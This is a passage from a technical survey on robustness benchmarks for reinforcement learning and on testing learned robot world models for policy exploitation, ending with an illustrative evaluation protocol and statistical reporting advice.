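Two of the suite's disturbances are close to the feature tests in the previous section. The irrelevant features are fresh random noise at every step. With only these features added, D4PG and DMPO still reached their best performance on every task except the humanoid, though sometimes more slowly. This result is weak evidence about agents with a learned model, because D4PG and DMPO have no model whose capacity the extra features could use up, and random noise, unlike the distractors that hurt MBPO on Hopper, has no pattern for a model to learn.

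The other disturbance is sensor failure. A stuck sensor repeats its last reading, and a dropped sensor sends a default value. Both failures significantly reduced performance. They remove information only temporarily, so they don't test the permanent removal of a feature.

### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) mainly tests robustness to changes in physical properties. It has six tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Inverted Pendulum and Humanoid Stand Up. In most of them, the experimenter can vary up to three properties at once, such as the friction of the floor and the masses of two body parts. The experimenter can also apply forces to parts of the robot.

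To estimate the worst case, the suite takes evenly spaced values from each property's range and runs the policy in every combination. Ten values for each of three properties would give 1,000 environments. The true worst case may lie between the tested values, so the estimate can be too optimistic.

Zouitine and colleagues tested five agents on five of the tasks, varying three properties and using ten random seeds. All five agents build on TD3, a model-free algorithm. The scores are scaled so that 0 matches ordinary TD3 and 1 matches M2TD3.

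| Agent | How it trains | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | Against the properties that most lower its critic's estimate | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | With random properties in each episode | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | Against an adversary that pushes the robot | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| TD3 | With the reference properties only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NR-MDP | Against an adversary that alters its actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |

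As with the two gaits, M2TD3 had the highest worst-case return overall, and domain randomisation had the highest average. The trade-off was largest on Ant, where M2TD3 had a worst-case return of 2,323 and an average of 5,577, while domain randomisation had a worst case of 20 and an average of 7,501. RARL's trade-off was less attractive, since it improved on TD3's worst case but had a lower average on three of the five tasks.

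Some of the differences are much less certain than they appear in the table. On Humanoid Stand Up, TD3 and M2TD3 had worst-case returns of 64,577 and 71,901, an 11% difference, with standard deviations of about 17,000 and 24,000. The scale counts this difference as a full point. It also magnifies NR-MDP's result on the same task to −2.22. Without that task, NR-MDP's worst-case average would be about −0.18 instead of −0.58.

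The uncertainty sets also affect the ranking. The reference mass of Hopper's torso is 3.53, but the suite tests masses from 0.1 to 3.0. TD3 trains at the reference mass, which is outside this range, so its Hopper score measures only its performance on a lighter robot.

### Robust Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers many more kinds of disturbance. It has over 60 tasks, including controlling robot arms and humanoid robots, as well as tasks that have safety constraints or involve several cooperating agents. A disturbance can alter the state or reward the agent observes, the agent's action, or the environment itself, although not every task supports all of these. Disturbances can be random or adversarial and can occur at every step or only occasionally.

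The experimenter can apply disturbances throughout training or only afterwards. On HalfCheetah, Gu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the states or actions of PPO, a common model-free agent. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when the agent had trained without noise. In another experiment, on Ant, gravity rose and fell between its normal strength and twice that, and the wind also varied. OMPO, an agent designed for changing dynamics, did much worse under these changes than in a stable environment.

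PCRPO, an agent designed to respect safety constraints, performed better on a walking task with some disturbances than with none. Gu and colleagues suggest that suitable disturbances during training may improve performance. Because disturbances don't always lower return, a suite needs an undisturbed run of the same agent for comparison.

One of the adversaries is a large language model. It receives the observed state along with the current and previous rewards, and outputs an altered state. On Ant, its alterations reduced PPO's return more than random noise from the same range did, and more frequent attacks reduced it further. But the language model only follows a written instruction to disturb the agent and isn't trained to find the most harmful alteration, so an agent that withstands it may still fail in the worst case that the robust objective describes.

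Gu and colleagues report these results as learning curves, usually from three seeds in single-agent experiments and five in multi-agent ones. That is enough seeds to show large drops in performance, but too few to rank agents with similar curves.

### What the suites leave out

The next table compares the three suites, as their papers describe them, on five features of the tests in earlier sections.

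| Feature | Real-World RL suite | RRLS | Robust Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies the learned model's capacity | No | No | No |
| Adds irrelevant features | Yes, random noise | No | No, but one task varies an object's colour |
| Removes features | Only temporarily, through sensor failures | No | No, but it can distort them |
| Records value-estimation bias | No | No | No |
| Includes a true-dynamics control | No | No | No |

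The Real-World RL suite comes closest to testing agents that have too many state features to model, but its only distractors are random noise. The Distracting Control Suite has harder distractors for agents that learn from images. In Robust Gymnasium's lifting task, the object's colour changes together with its position. This tests whether an agent relies on a misleading correlation, which is a different problem from having too many features.

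None of the three suites varies a learned model, and few of their agents have one. DBC, in Robust Gymnasium, is an exception because it learns to predict transitions. It uses these predictions to learn a compact representation of the state, not to plan or generate training data. Gu and colleagues kept the size of its networks fixed.

### The case for and against extending them

Existing suites already provide much of what these tests require. RRLS can read and set the physical properties of its robots. The Real-World RL suite has code for adding features, so replacing its random noise with a predictable sequence would be a small change. That suite also includes fixed datasets of 100 to 20,000 episodes, depending on the task and the chosen size. An experimenter could test the effect of model capacity by fitting small and large models to the same dataset.

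The main objection to tests that shrink an agent's learned model or replace it with the true dynamics is that many robust agents have no learned model. TD3, for example, learns directly from the environment's transitions. A suite that required these tests would exclude most of the agents it was built to compare. It would also need access to each agent's internals, whereas existing suites only need the agent to choose actions.

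This objection applies fully to two rows of the table, capacity and the true-dynamics control. An experimenter can add or remove features for any agent and measure value-estimation bias for any agent with a critic, so these tests could be standard. The capacity test and the true-dynamics control could be reserved for agents that learn a model.

Measuring bias in robust agents needs extra care, however, because their critics may estimate the return in a different environment from the test's. For example, the careful gait earns 60 on a slippery floor and 65 on a normal one. A critic trained to predict the worst case should estimate 60, so on a normal floor it will appear to underestimate by 5 even though it has made no error.

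Under domain randomisation, the floor can act like a hidden feature. A critic with no information about the floor should estimate the fast gait's average return across floors, 80, so a test on the slippery floor alone would show it overestimating by 60. M2TD3 avoids this problem because its critic receives the physical properties as an input, so an experimenter can compare its estimate with the return measured under the same dynamics.

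## How are large learned world models tested for exploitation?

Robustness suites test a policy in a changed environment, whereas researchers working with the large world models now common in robotics test the learned model itself. Many of these models are video generators that take a few camera images and a sequence of robot commands and predict what the cameras would record if the robot carried out the commands. Latent world models, such as V-JEPA 2, predict a compressed description of future images instead of the pixels.

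Researchers use large learned world models to rank finished policies by running each one in the model and comparing success rates, which saves time on physical robots. They also use the models to train policies or plan actions by searching for behaviour that scores well in the model. Training requires correct predictions for every policy the optimiser might reach, whereas ranking requires them only for a few policies chosen in advance. The optimiser also tends to move towards policies that the model overrates.

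### The L0–L7 ladder

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, sort the evidence about such models into eight levels.

| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0: visual plausibility | Does the output look like real video? | Image-quality scores, human preference |
| L1: logged-future prediction | Does it match what happened next in a recording? | Pixel error on held-out recordings |
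| L2: semantic alignment | Does it match the instruction and the scene? | Ratings by a vision-language model |
| L3: physical plausibility | Does it obey physics and geometry? | Tests of contact, depth and object permanence |
| L4: action controllability | Do different actions have the right effects? | Error in the robot's or object's path under chosen actions |
| L5: outcome fidelity | Are the predicted rewards and successes correct? | Accuracy of predicted success |
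| L6: policy ranking | Does the model order policies as the environment does? | Correlation between the two sets of scores |
| L7: usefulness for optimisation | Does using the model improve decisions? | Success of policies trained or planned with the model |

Yu and colleagues warn against treating the levels as a single scale, because the levels mix several distinctions, such as looks versus usefulness and fixed versus optimised policies. They suggest L4 as the minimum for a model meant to guide decisions, since a model can do well on lower levels even if its predictions don't depend on the robot's commands.

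A world model that scores higher on prediction quality can still do worse when a robot uses it to perform a task. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot world models, tested models that predict touch as well as vision. In a task that involved inserting an HDMI plug, Genie Envisioner's touch predictions were structurally more similar to the real signals than Vidar's (0.456 versus 0.278), and the two models scored about equally on a second measure of prediction quality. Yet the robot succeeded in seven of ten trials with Vidar and in none with Genie Envisioner.

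L7 is the most direct evidence of usefulness, but it tests more than the world model. In some of the *WorldArena 2.0* tests, for example, a separate network called a decoder turns the predicted future into robot commands. On a task with a bottle, the robot succeeded in 66% of trials when the decoder received the true future frames, 33% when it received them in shuffled order, and 32% when it received none. The decoder clearly used the future frames, but the robot could succeed in 32% of trials without any world model.

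### The exploitability gap

A paper can reach L7 by reporting only that a trained policy improved, which does not show whether the policy also exploited the model. Yu and colleagues therefore propose an *exploitability gap*. In the notation used earlier for returns in the model and the environment, it is

XGap = J_M(π̂) − J_E(π̂)

where π̂ is a policy that an optimiser produced using the model. This is the return gap, measured for the policy most likely to benefit from the model's errors. They pair it with *policy lift*, the improvement in the environment over a baseline policy.

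Suppose a policy succeeds in 50% of trials before training, both in the model and in the environment. After training, it succeeds in 90% of trials in the model and 60% in the environment. The lift is 10 points and the exploitability gap is 30. Someone who saw only the lift would conclude that training had worked, although three-quarters of the improvement in the model did not carry over to the environment.

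This return gap, like any other, needs a baseline, and the gap before training is a natural choice. The increase in the gap equals the agent's gain in return in the model minus its gain in the environment. Even a large increase is not exploitation in the formal sense unless the model and the environment rank policies in opposite orders.

Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty papers that use robot world models to train policies, evaluate them or generate data for them. Most of the evidence was at L1 or L7, and many papers reported only those two levels. About a dozen measured policy ranking, and essentially none reported an exploitability gap. The closest were Kinema4D, which compared success in the model with true success for fixed rollouts, and WHALE, which tested the model's uncertainty estimates. These counts are based on the measures the survey lists for each paper, not on a check of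 every appendix, so they may miss a few cases.

### Ranking eight policies

In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a video world model trained on 30,110 hours of recordings from 22 types of robot. They tested whether it could rank eight versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Each version attempted ten tasks from the same 300 starting states in both LIBERO, a physics simulator, and PrimeSim. Success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%.

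LIBERO uses the positions of objects to decide whether the robot has succeeded, but a generated video doesn't record those positions. In PrimeSim, an image classifier checked every frame instead, and an episode counted as a success if any frame passed.

PrimeSim ranked all eight policies in the same order as LIBERO. Its estimates differed from the simulator's success rates by 2.8 points on average and by no more than 7.0. A comparison model, a publicly available video generator fine-tuned on the same set of tasks, had an average error of 8.3 points and underrated the three strongest policies. Subtracting its errors from the simulator's figures gives its estimates:

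| Success in LIBERO | Comparison model's error | Comparison model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | −12.0 | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | −12.7 | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | −18.3 | 66.7% |

The comparison model gave the best policy the lowest score of the three. Anyone who used it to choose among them would have picked the second-best policy, which was 3 points worse. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.91 with the simulator's, because the eight policies differed so widely that most pairs were easy to rank.

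PrimeSim's perfect ranking is strong evidence that it can separate good policies from poor ones, but weaker evidence that it can separate similar ones. Its average error is about as large as the 3-point differences between the top three policies. With 300 trials, a success rate near 80% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so even the simulator's own ranking of those three is uncertain.

### From ranking to training

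Good rankings of fixed policies do not show that a policy optimised in the model will transfer. All eight versions of OpenVLA-OFT had learned by imitating demonstrations, so they probably kept to fairly familiar situations. Optimisation can lead a policy away from those situations if the model predicts more success elsewhere.

Selection also magnifies errors that look harmless in a ranking test. Suppose a model's errors vary randomly between policies, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. In a test of eight policies, most estimates would fall within 7 points of the truth. But if an optimiser compared 1,000 equally good policies, the model would overrate its top-scoring policy by about 11 points on average. This calculation treats the errors as independent, whereas a real optimiser can exploit the same error across successive policies and make it larger.

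The effects of small changes in action matter particularly for training, because optimisers often improve a policy through many small adjustments. On a separate benchmark of how well models follow actions, PrimeSim beat five other models on four of the five tests. It came second on the fifth, which measures the response to changes in individual actions, scoring 70.2 against the leader's 77.0.

Davies and colleagues also trained a policy inside PrimeSim for 200 steps using GRPO, which runs a group of attempts (eight in this case) and makes the actions in the better-scoring ones more likely. They used LIBERO only for evaluation.

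| | Success in PrimeSim | Success in LIBERO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.1% | 61.7% | −1.6 |
| After training | 71.9% | 73.2% | −1.3 |
| Improvement | 11.8 | 11.5 | 0.3 |

The last row of the table gives the exploitability gap, which none of the forty surveyed papers reported, although Davies and colleagues do not use that term. Nearly all of the policy's improvement in the world model carried over to the simulator, so the policy gained little from false successes.

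The result comes from one training run, which Davies and colleagues deliberately kept short, and longer training could expose errors that 200 steps did not. The success classifier may be a weak point because a single misjudged frame earns the full reward. If the classifier wrongly passed one frame in 1,000, independently each time, a failed attempt lasting 200 frames would have an 18% chance of counting as a success. A policy could also learn to produce such frames more often.

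Errors in opposite directions could also cancel out in the averages. The gap would be −1.3 points if PrimeSim wrongly recorded success in 10% of episodes and failure in 11.3%. An experimenter can check for this by comparing the two sets of runs episode by episode, provided they start from the same states. Repeating the comparison at regular intervals in a much longer run would show whether the gap starts to grow.

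### Seven world models as training environments

Jin and colleagues compared seven world models for training a policy. The two tasks, pressing a bell and adjusting a bottle, came from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator of two-armed robots. The initial policy had learned from 1,000 expert demonstrations. Jin and colleagues used another 3,000 simulator trajectories to adapt the world models and to train a reward model that scores images. They then trained the policy with GRPO in each world model and measured its success in RoboTwin. The table shows results for the trained reward model and three of the seven world models.

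| Where the policy trained | Click Bell | Adjust Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| iVideoGPT | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| Ctrl-World | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| WoVR | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| RoboTwin itself | 87.3% | 78.9% |

On Click Bell, training in WoVR produced 72% as much improvement as training in the simulator. On Adjust Bottle, training in Ctrl-World produced 66% as much. Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other rewards, one from a vision-language model and one based on similarity to an image of the goal. Training improved on the initial policy in all 42 combinations of world model, task and reward. On each task, the same world model performed best with every reward, so its success did not depend on the quirks of one reward model.

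Errors in the world models explain only part of the remaining difference from training in RoboTwin, because the simulator-trained policy also received RoboTwin's own reward, which depends on the true positions of objects. Training a policy in RoboTwin with the image-based reward would separate the two effects. If that policy reached 80% on Click Bell, for example, the reward would account for about 7 points of WoVR's 12-point shortfall and the world model for 5.

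Each of these scores is also the highest that any checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, reached during training. Jin and colleagues picked the best checkpoint using the same fixed set of RoboTwin episodes on which they reported its success rate, which favours lucky checkpoints. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 60% and tested on 500 episodes. If the sampling errors were independent, the best checkpoint would score about 64% on average. Using the same episodes for every checkpoint probably makes the bias smaller. The bias could hardly explain WoVR's 31-point improvement on Click Bell, but it could easily explain iVideoGPT's 1-point improvement on Adjust Bottle. Each configuration also had only one training seed.

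Choosing the best checkpoint is a more serious problem in a test of exploitation because it can hide the exploitation. A policy might rise from 44% to 75% as it learns the task, then fall to 40% as it begins to exploit the model, and the published score would still be 75%. Someone training entirely in the world model would see the policy's score there keep rising and would not know when to stop. Jin and colleagues describe stable progress in their training curves for Click Bell, which is some evidence against such a collapse on that task. Reporting the final checkpoint alongside the best one would show whether any run collapsed.

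Jin and colleagues report each policy's success in RoboTwin but not in the world model that trained it, so their results do not show the exploitability gap. They acknowledge that policies may have exploited the rewards during training.

They also ran a small test on a physical robot that had to reach for a bottle, grasp it and lift it. Average progress through these stages was 10% for the initial policy, 25% for the policy trained in WoVR and 30% for the one trained in Ctrl-World. Each policy had ten trials, so the difference between 10% and 30% equals two complete lifts. The direction is encouraging, but ten trials are too few to estimate the benefit reliably, and the scores include partial progress as well as completed lifts. A low score could also reflect differences between simulated and physical robots that have little to do with exploitation. A policy trained in RoboTwin itself, tested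 on the same robot, would help separate these explanations.

### Searching for the largest gap

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose training the model against an adversary. The adversary looks for the policy whose return in the model differs most from its return in the environment, and the model learns to reduce that difference:

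min over models of [ max over policies of |J_E(π) − J_M(π)| ]

They first prove a guarantee for a repeated version of this game. In each round the adversary picks a policy, and the learner picks a model and pays a loss for its prediction errors along that policy's trajectories. The average difference in return, over all rounds, is at most

γR/(1 − γ)^(3/2) × √(½(L + regret per round))

R is the largest possible reward per step, and L is the lowest average loss that any single model in the class could have achieved. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus that model's total loss. A good learning algorithm makes the regret per round shrink towards zero, so its average loss approaches L. L stays above zero if every model in the class is inadequate. It also stays above zero in an environment with random discrete outcomes, even if the class contains a perfect model, because the loss includes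 randomness that no model can predict.

The bound is loose at long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the factor before the square root is 990. The bound then guarantees an average difference below 1 only if L and the regret per round add up to less than about two millionths.

Searching over all policies takes a lot of compute, so the practical version replaces the adversary with a discriminator, a network that tries to tell real transitions from simulated ones. The guarantee depends on how much more often a policy can visit a state-action pair than that pair appears in the training data. If a policy can reach a transition the data never covers, the guarantee fails. Dann and colleagues also acknowledge that this version trains the model to be accurate wherever there is data, rather than concentrating on errors a policy could exploit.

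This weakens one of their arguments about inadequate models, that a small model trained only to predict returns could ignore an irrelevant feature, such as a television showing static. A discriminator that receives the static as input can use it to recognise simulated transitions, so the practical version does not clearly have the same advantage.

Dann and colleagues define a second reinforcement-learning problem, the *Error-MDP*, to find transitions that need more data. It keeps the environment's true dynamics but replaces the reward with the distance between the true and predicted next states, so an agent that maximises the reward seeks out the model's mistakes. Dann and colleagues prove that the largest difference in return for any policy is at most γL_v times the best return in the Error-MDP, where L_v limits how quickly the value can change between nearby states.

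This theorem gives only an upper bound, although Dann and colleagues call it a duality. In the earlier cart-and-lamp example, if the model always got the lamp's brightness wrong by 3, the error-seeking agent would receive 3 points per step, for a discounted total of 300 with γ = 0.99. The cart's return would still be the same in the model as in the environment, because brightness has no effect on value.

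In continuous-control experiments, including a controlled two-dimensional scenario, the method reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered for the task by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Policies trained only in the learned model performed almost as well as possible in the true environment. These results are promising for training, but lower prediction error in important regions is only indirect evidence that policies exploit the model less.

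The search could also serve as a test. Dann and colleagues suggest reporting the largest difference in return over a set of policies kept out of training. An experimenter could also freeze the model and train an adversary to find policies with large differences. A large difference would prove that the model can be badly wrong about some policy, but a small one would be weaker evidence that the model is accurate, because the search might have missed a worse case.

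The largest difference may also belong to a policy that no optimiser would choose, as in this example:

| Policy | Return in the model | Return in the environment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Largest gap | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| Largest gap among policies the model ranks above the reference | 110 | 70 | 40 |

An optimiser working in the model would choose the reference over the second policy, so that policy's 55-point gap would do little harm. The third policy has a smaller gap, but the optimiser would choose it over the reference and lose 25 points of return in the environment. A search for exploitation should therefore consider only policies that score higher in the model than a known reference.

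Such a search needs many trials in the environment, which is practical in a simulator such as RoboTwin but slow and possibly dangerous on a physical robot. To reduce the number of trials, Yu and colleagues propose using only the model to search for the behaviours with the highest predicted returns, then running a safe selection of them in the environment. This can miss policies whose predicted returns are too high but not among the highest, though an optimiser would be less likely to choose those.

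## How could one protocol be used across environments?

Published results cannot show whether one agent copes better than another with a model that is too small. Abbas and colleagues varied model size on Acrobot and retuned the learning rate for each size. Voelcker and colleagues varied model size on Hopper with a different agent, without retuning the learning rate for each size. If one agent lost less return than the other, the reason could be the task, the code or the tuning rather than the agent.

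### Why results do not carry over

Changing only the task can reverse a conclusion. Voelcker and colleagues fixed a bug in their code and reran their comparison of VaGraM with MBPO, using eight seeds. VaGraM was unstable on Ant, so they added a normalisation method from earlier work to test whether sharp value gradients were the cause. The instability disappeared, but performance got worse on HalfCheetah and Walker. Reporting only the better version of VaGraM for each robot would have hidden the fact that neither version did well on all three.

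The corrected comparison leaves out Humanoid because no algorithm performed satisfactorily on it. Janner and colleagues included Humanoid in the original MBPO experiments, but they used their own code. VaGraM's comparison used a reimplementation, which may explain part of the difference.

Results may not carry over even between two versions of the same robot. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) compared agents on the Hopper tasks from Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. The Control Suite's Hopper has an extra controllable joint, keeps the reward at each step between 0 and 1, and lets an episode continue after a fall. They also tested Gym's Hopper without the rule that ends an episode after a fall. Each agent had 30 runs.

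| Agent | Gym's Hopper | Gym's Hopper, no ending after a fall | Control Suite's Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Solved the task | Similar return | Struggled |
| MBPO | As good as SAC or better | Struggled | Earned no reward |
| ALM | As good as SAC or better | Similar return | Earned no reward |

MBPO and ALM still performed poorly on the Control Suite's version after moderate tuning. Learned models can work there, since TD-MPC2 performs strongly. Voelcker and colleagues recommend describing tasks by measurable properties, because a label such as "legged robot" evidently does not predict which agents will succeed.

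Different scoring rules can also distort comparisons. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues examined five agents that learn Atari games from little data in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). Some papers had reported the highest score an agent reached during training, and others its score at the end. The published results ranked the agent CURL above another, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's scoring rule to DER, DER scored far higher than CURL.

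### An illustrative protocol

The following protocol is an illustration, not an existing standard. It assumes simulated environments, because some of the measurements require many extra runs.

A reference agent must be able to learn every task, because an agent that earns no reward under normal conditions cannot show a drop when conditions get worse. MBPO is a natural reference because the Hopper experiments on capacity and distractors used it. A workable set of five tasks is the pendulum, Hopper, Ant, and the Gym and Control Suite versions of Walker. Ant is useful because VaGraM became unstable on it. MBPO does relatively well on both versions of Walker, so comparing them can show whether a finding holds across benchmarks. Choosing tasks that MBPO can learn favours agents that resemble it, so a larger set could include tasks that only another reference agent, such as TD-MPC2, can learn.

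A network's capacity can be too low for one task and more than enough for another. Three layers of 64 units were too few for MBPO's usual models on Hopper, but one layer of 16 approximated the pendulum's dynamics well. The protocol therefore sets capacity relative to the *smallest sufficient model*, which is the narrowest network, at a fixed depth, with which the reference agent keeps 95% of the return it earns with a full-size model. If this model has 128 units per layer on Hopper and 16 on the pendulum, testing three-quarters, a half, a quarter and an eighth of that width means using 96, 64, 32 and 16 units on Hopper, and 12, 8, 4 and 2 on the pendulum.

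All agents with the same network architecture should use the same widths. VaGraM, for example, needs a smaller model than MBPO on Hopper, and the results would not show this advantage if each agent started from its own smallest sufficient model.

The distractor and feature-removal tests also use the smallest sufficient model. A full-size network has far more spare capacity on the pendulum than on Hopper, so the same relative number of distractors would probably do less harm on the pendulum.

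The protocol scales the number of distractors to each environment, adding 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original number of features. After rounding, this is 6, 11, 17 and 22 distractors on Hopper, which has 11 features, and 2, 3, 5 and 6 on the pendulum, which has three. A fixed number would affect the two environments unequally, since adding 15 distractors gives Hopper a little over twice its original number of features but gives the pendulum six times as many. The Hopper values roughly span the range from 5 distractors, where MBPO still did well, to 20, where both MBPO and VaGraM failed.

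The rule that generates the distractors also needs to change. On Hopper, a random matrix made each distractor's next value depend on all the others, so adding distractors made each one harder to predict. The sum of n independent random terms typically grows in proportion to √n, so a small error in every distractor has about twice as much effect after one step with 20 distractors as with 5. If each distractor followed its own independent rule, adding more would not make the others harder to predict.

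Hiding the velocity could reduce the return a lot on one task and very little on another. On each task, the experimenter therefore hides each feature in turn from the reference agent's model alone and measures the lost return. The protocol then uses the three features whose removal comes closest to reducing the return by 10%, 30% and 60%. The pendulum has only three features, so the experimenter uses all of them, whatever their effects.

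| Change | Levels | Number of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Smallest sufficient model, original state | 1 |
| Narrower model | 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of the sufficient width | 4 |
| Added distractors | 1/2, 1, 1½ and 2 times the original number of features | 4 |
| Feature hidden from the model | Small, medium and large effect | 3 |

A control run with the true dynamics shows how much of a loss remains without model errors. SAC, given the same number of real steps, is a model-free baseline. If an agent with a narrow model gets less reward than SAC, it might do better without the model.

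Each agent gets the same tuning budget, for example 20 combinations of settings, and must use one combination on all five tasks, so an experimenter could not switch VaGraM's normalisation on for Ant and off for Walker. For each narrower model, the experimenter retunes only its learning rate, choosing from four values.

The final runs must use new random seeds. Suppose all combinations of settings are equally good, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 20 will then score about 19 points above the true average, and the best of five about 12. Without new seeds, an agent tuned over 20 combinations would appear about 7 points better by chance than one tuned over five.

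For every condition, the experimenter records the return, the value-estimation bias and the return gap. The experimenter also runs a fixed set of reference policies in the model and the environment to check whether their ranking differs between the two. Using 200 state-action pairs with three runs from each would give a standard error of about 2.7 for the mean bias, under the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of sampling designs. At 1,000 steps per run, each bias measurement takes 600,000 environment steps. These steps require much less compute than training steps because the agent does not update its networks.

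### The cost and what the cheaper design misses

The 12 conditions, five tasks and ten seeds require 600 training runs per agent. Tuning and the true-dynamics control add about as many again:

| Item | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | 12 conditions × 5 tasks × 10 seeds | 600 |
| True-dynamics control | 5 conditions × 5 tasks × 10 seeds | 250 |
| Tuning the main settings | 20 combinations × 5 tasks × 2 seeds | 200 |
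| Retuning the learning rate | 4 values × 4 widths × 5 tasks × 2 seeds | 160 |
| Total per agent | | 1,210 |

The control has no learned model to shrink or hide features from, so it needs only five conditions: the original state and the four distractor levels. SAC needs the same five conditions, so its 250 final runs can serve as the baseline for every agent. Finding the smallest sufficient models and choosing which features to hide also require runs, but these are done only once.

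Each factor also has an unchanged level, so testing every combination would require five widths, five numbers of distractors and four feature settings. This gives 100 conditions and 5,000 runs per agent before tuning. If a run took half a day on one graphics processor, the 600 runs would take 300 processor-days and the 5,000 runs would take 2,500.

The 12-condition design changes one factor at a time, so it cannot detect interactions. Suppose an agent keeps 90% of its return with a half-width model and 80% with distractors. If the effects were independent, it would keep 72% with both. But it might keep only 30%, because the small model lacks the capacity to represent the distractors. Combined distractions had a similar interaction effect in the Distracting Control Suite.

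A compromise is to add three conditions, each combining middle levels of two factors. This requires another 150 runs and would reveal large interactions between pairs of factors at those levels. It could still miss interactions that appear only at extreme levels or when all three factors change.

### Combining scores from different tasks

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so averaging them directly would give the most weight to the task with the largest numbers. Agarwal and colleagues use normalised scores:

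normalised score = (return − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

For Atari games, the low reference is usually a random agent and the high one an average human. In this protocol, they could be a random policy and MBPO with a full-size model. If these policies earn 20 and 3,200 on Hopper, an agent that earns 1,610 has a normalised score of 0.5. The references should stay fixed across studies and be far apart, unlike those for RRLS's Humanoid Stand Up.

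The experimenter can divide bias and the return gap by the same range, measured in discounted returns. If this range is 240, a bias of 24 becomes 0.1, however well the agent performs. Using the range avoids dividing by a return close to zero.

To combine tasks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. Suppose four runs on each of two tasks give these normalised scores:

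| Task | Scores |
|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 |
| B | 0.0, 0.1, 0.6, 3.0 |

The ordinary mean is 0.89. The interquartile mean discards 0.0, 0.1, 1.0 and 3.0, and averages the other four to get 0.75. If the exceptional run had scored 1.1 instead of 3.0, the mean would fall to 0.65 but the interquartile mean would not change.

This resistance to outliers is a problem in a robustness test, because the lowest scores may be the most important ones. If an agent scores 1 in all 40 runs on four tasks and 0 in all ten runs on Ant, the interquartile mean is a perfect 1. The protocol therefore has to report every task separately. Two other measures from Agarwal and colleagues also help:

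- The *optimality gap* is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score, usually 1. In this example it is 0.2.
- A *performance profile* plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score. Here it would show that only 80% of runs score above zero.

### Measuring uncertainty

A *bootstrap confidence interval* estimates how much a result might change with different training runs. For each task, a program draws as many scores as there were runs, with replacement, so it can draw some more than once and others not at all. In the example above, it might draw 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for task A, and 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 and 3.0 for task B. The interquartile mean of this sample is 0.725. The program repeats this, say, 10,000 times and sorts the interquartile means. The middle 95% form the interval.

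Agarwal and colleagues tested this method on 26 Atari games, using 200 runs of one agent to approximate the true score. The intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Five tasks provide far fewer scores than 26, so the intervals may be less reliable here even with ten seeds. The program also draws scores only from the chosen tasks, so even a very narrow interval cannot show that a result would hold on a sixth task.

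For results on a single task, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap by default. The bootstrap usually needs more data than other methods to produce a narrow interval, so the paper suggests checking whether the scores meet the assumptions of a more powerful method, such as one based on Student's t-distribution.

Ten seeds are enough to detect only fairly large losses on one task. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of 0.2 × √(2/10), or about 0.09. A loss of less than about 0.18 could easily be due to chance. Averaging over five tasks lowers this threshold to about 0.08.

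Testing many conditions also makes false alarms more likely. Each agent has 11 comparisons with the unchanged condition. If none of the changes had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one 95% interval wrongly indicated a difference. One remedy in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With 11 comparisons, each would need an interval of about 99.5%.

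### Shared software

Shared code would remove many accidental differences between studies. The most obvious starting point is MBRL-Lib, a library for tasks with continuous states and actions (Pineda, Amos and colleagues, 2021). Its modelling and planning components are interchangeable, so an experimenter can replace the model without changing the rest of the agent. VaGraM's experiments and the comparison of Hopper tasks both used its version of MBPO.

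The library may need maintenance before anyone builds a protocol on it. As of May 2024, the latest change logged in its code repository, Facebook Research's *mbrl-lib* (2020), was from July 2023. Facebook Research's *Documentation for mbrl-lib* was still online in October 2025, but it lists Python 3.7 as the minimum version, while the package page, Facebook Research's *MBRL-Lib*, lists 3.8. A new protocol should specify exact software versions and reproduce known results before testing new agents.

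A bug in a shared library could affect dozens of studies, whereas VaGraM's bug affected one paper. Running the reference agent in a second, independent implementation on one or two tasks would catch some of these bugs. For the statistics, Agarwal and colleagues provide a library called *rliable*. They also urge researchers to publish the scores of individual runs so that others can reanalyse them.

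### Checking the design against a reporting card

Yu and colleagues propose a reporting card of twelve questions for papers on world models for decision-making. Most apply equally well to the smaller models here. The protocol has gaps on five of the questions but already provides answers to the other seven, which cover the model's intended use, the levels of evidence, how the agent controls its actions, the type of policy, the time horizon, whether training in the model improves real performance, and whether a policy can exploit the model.

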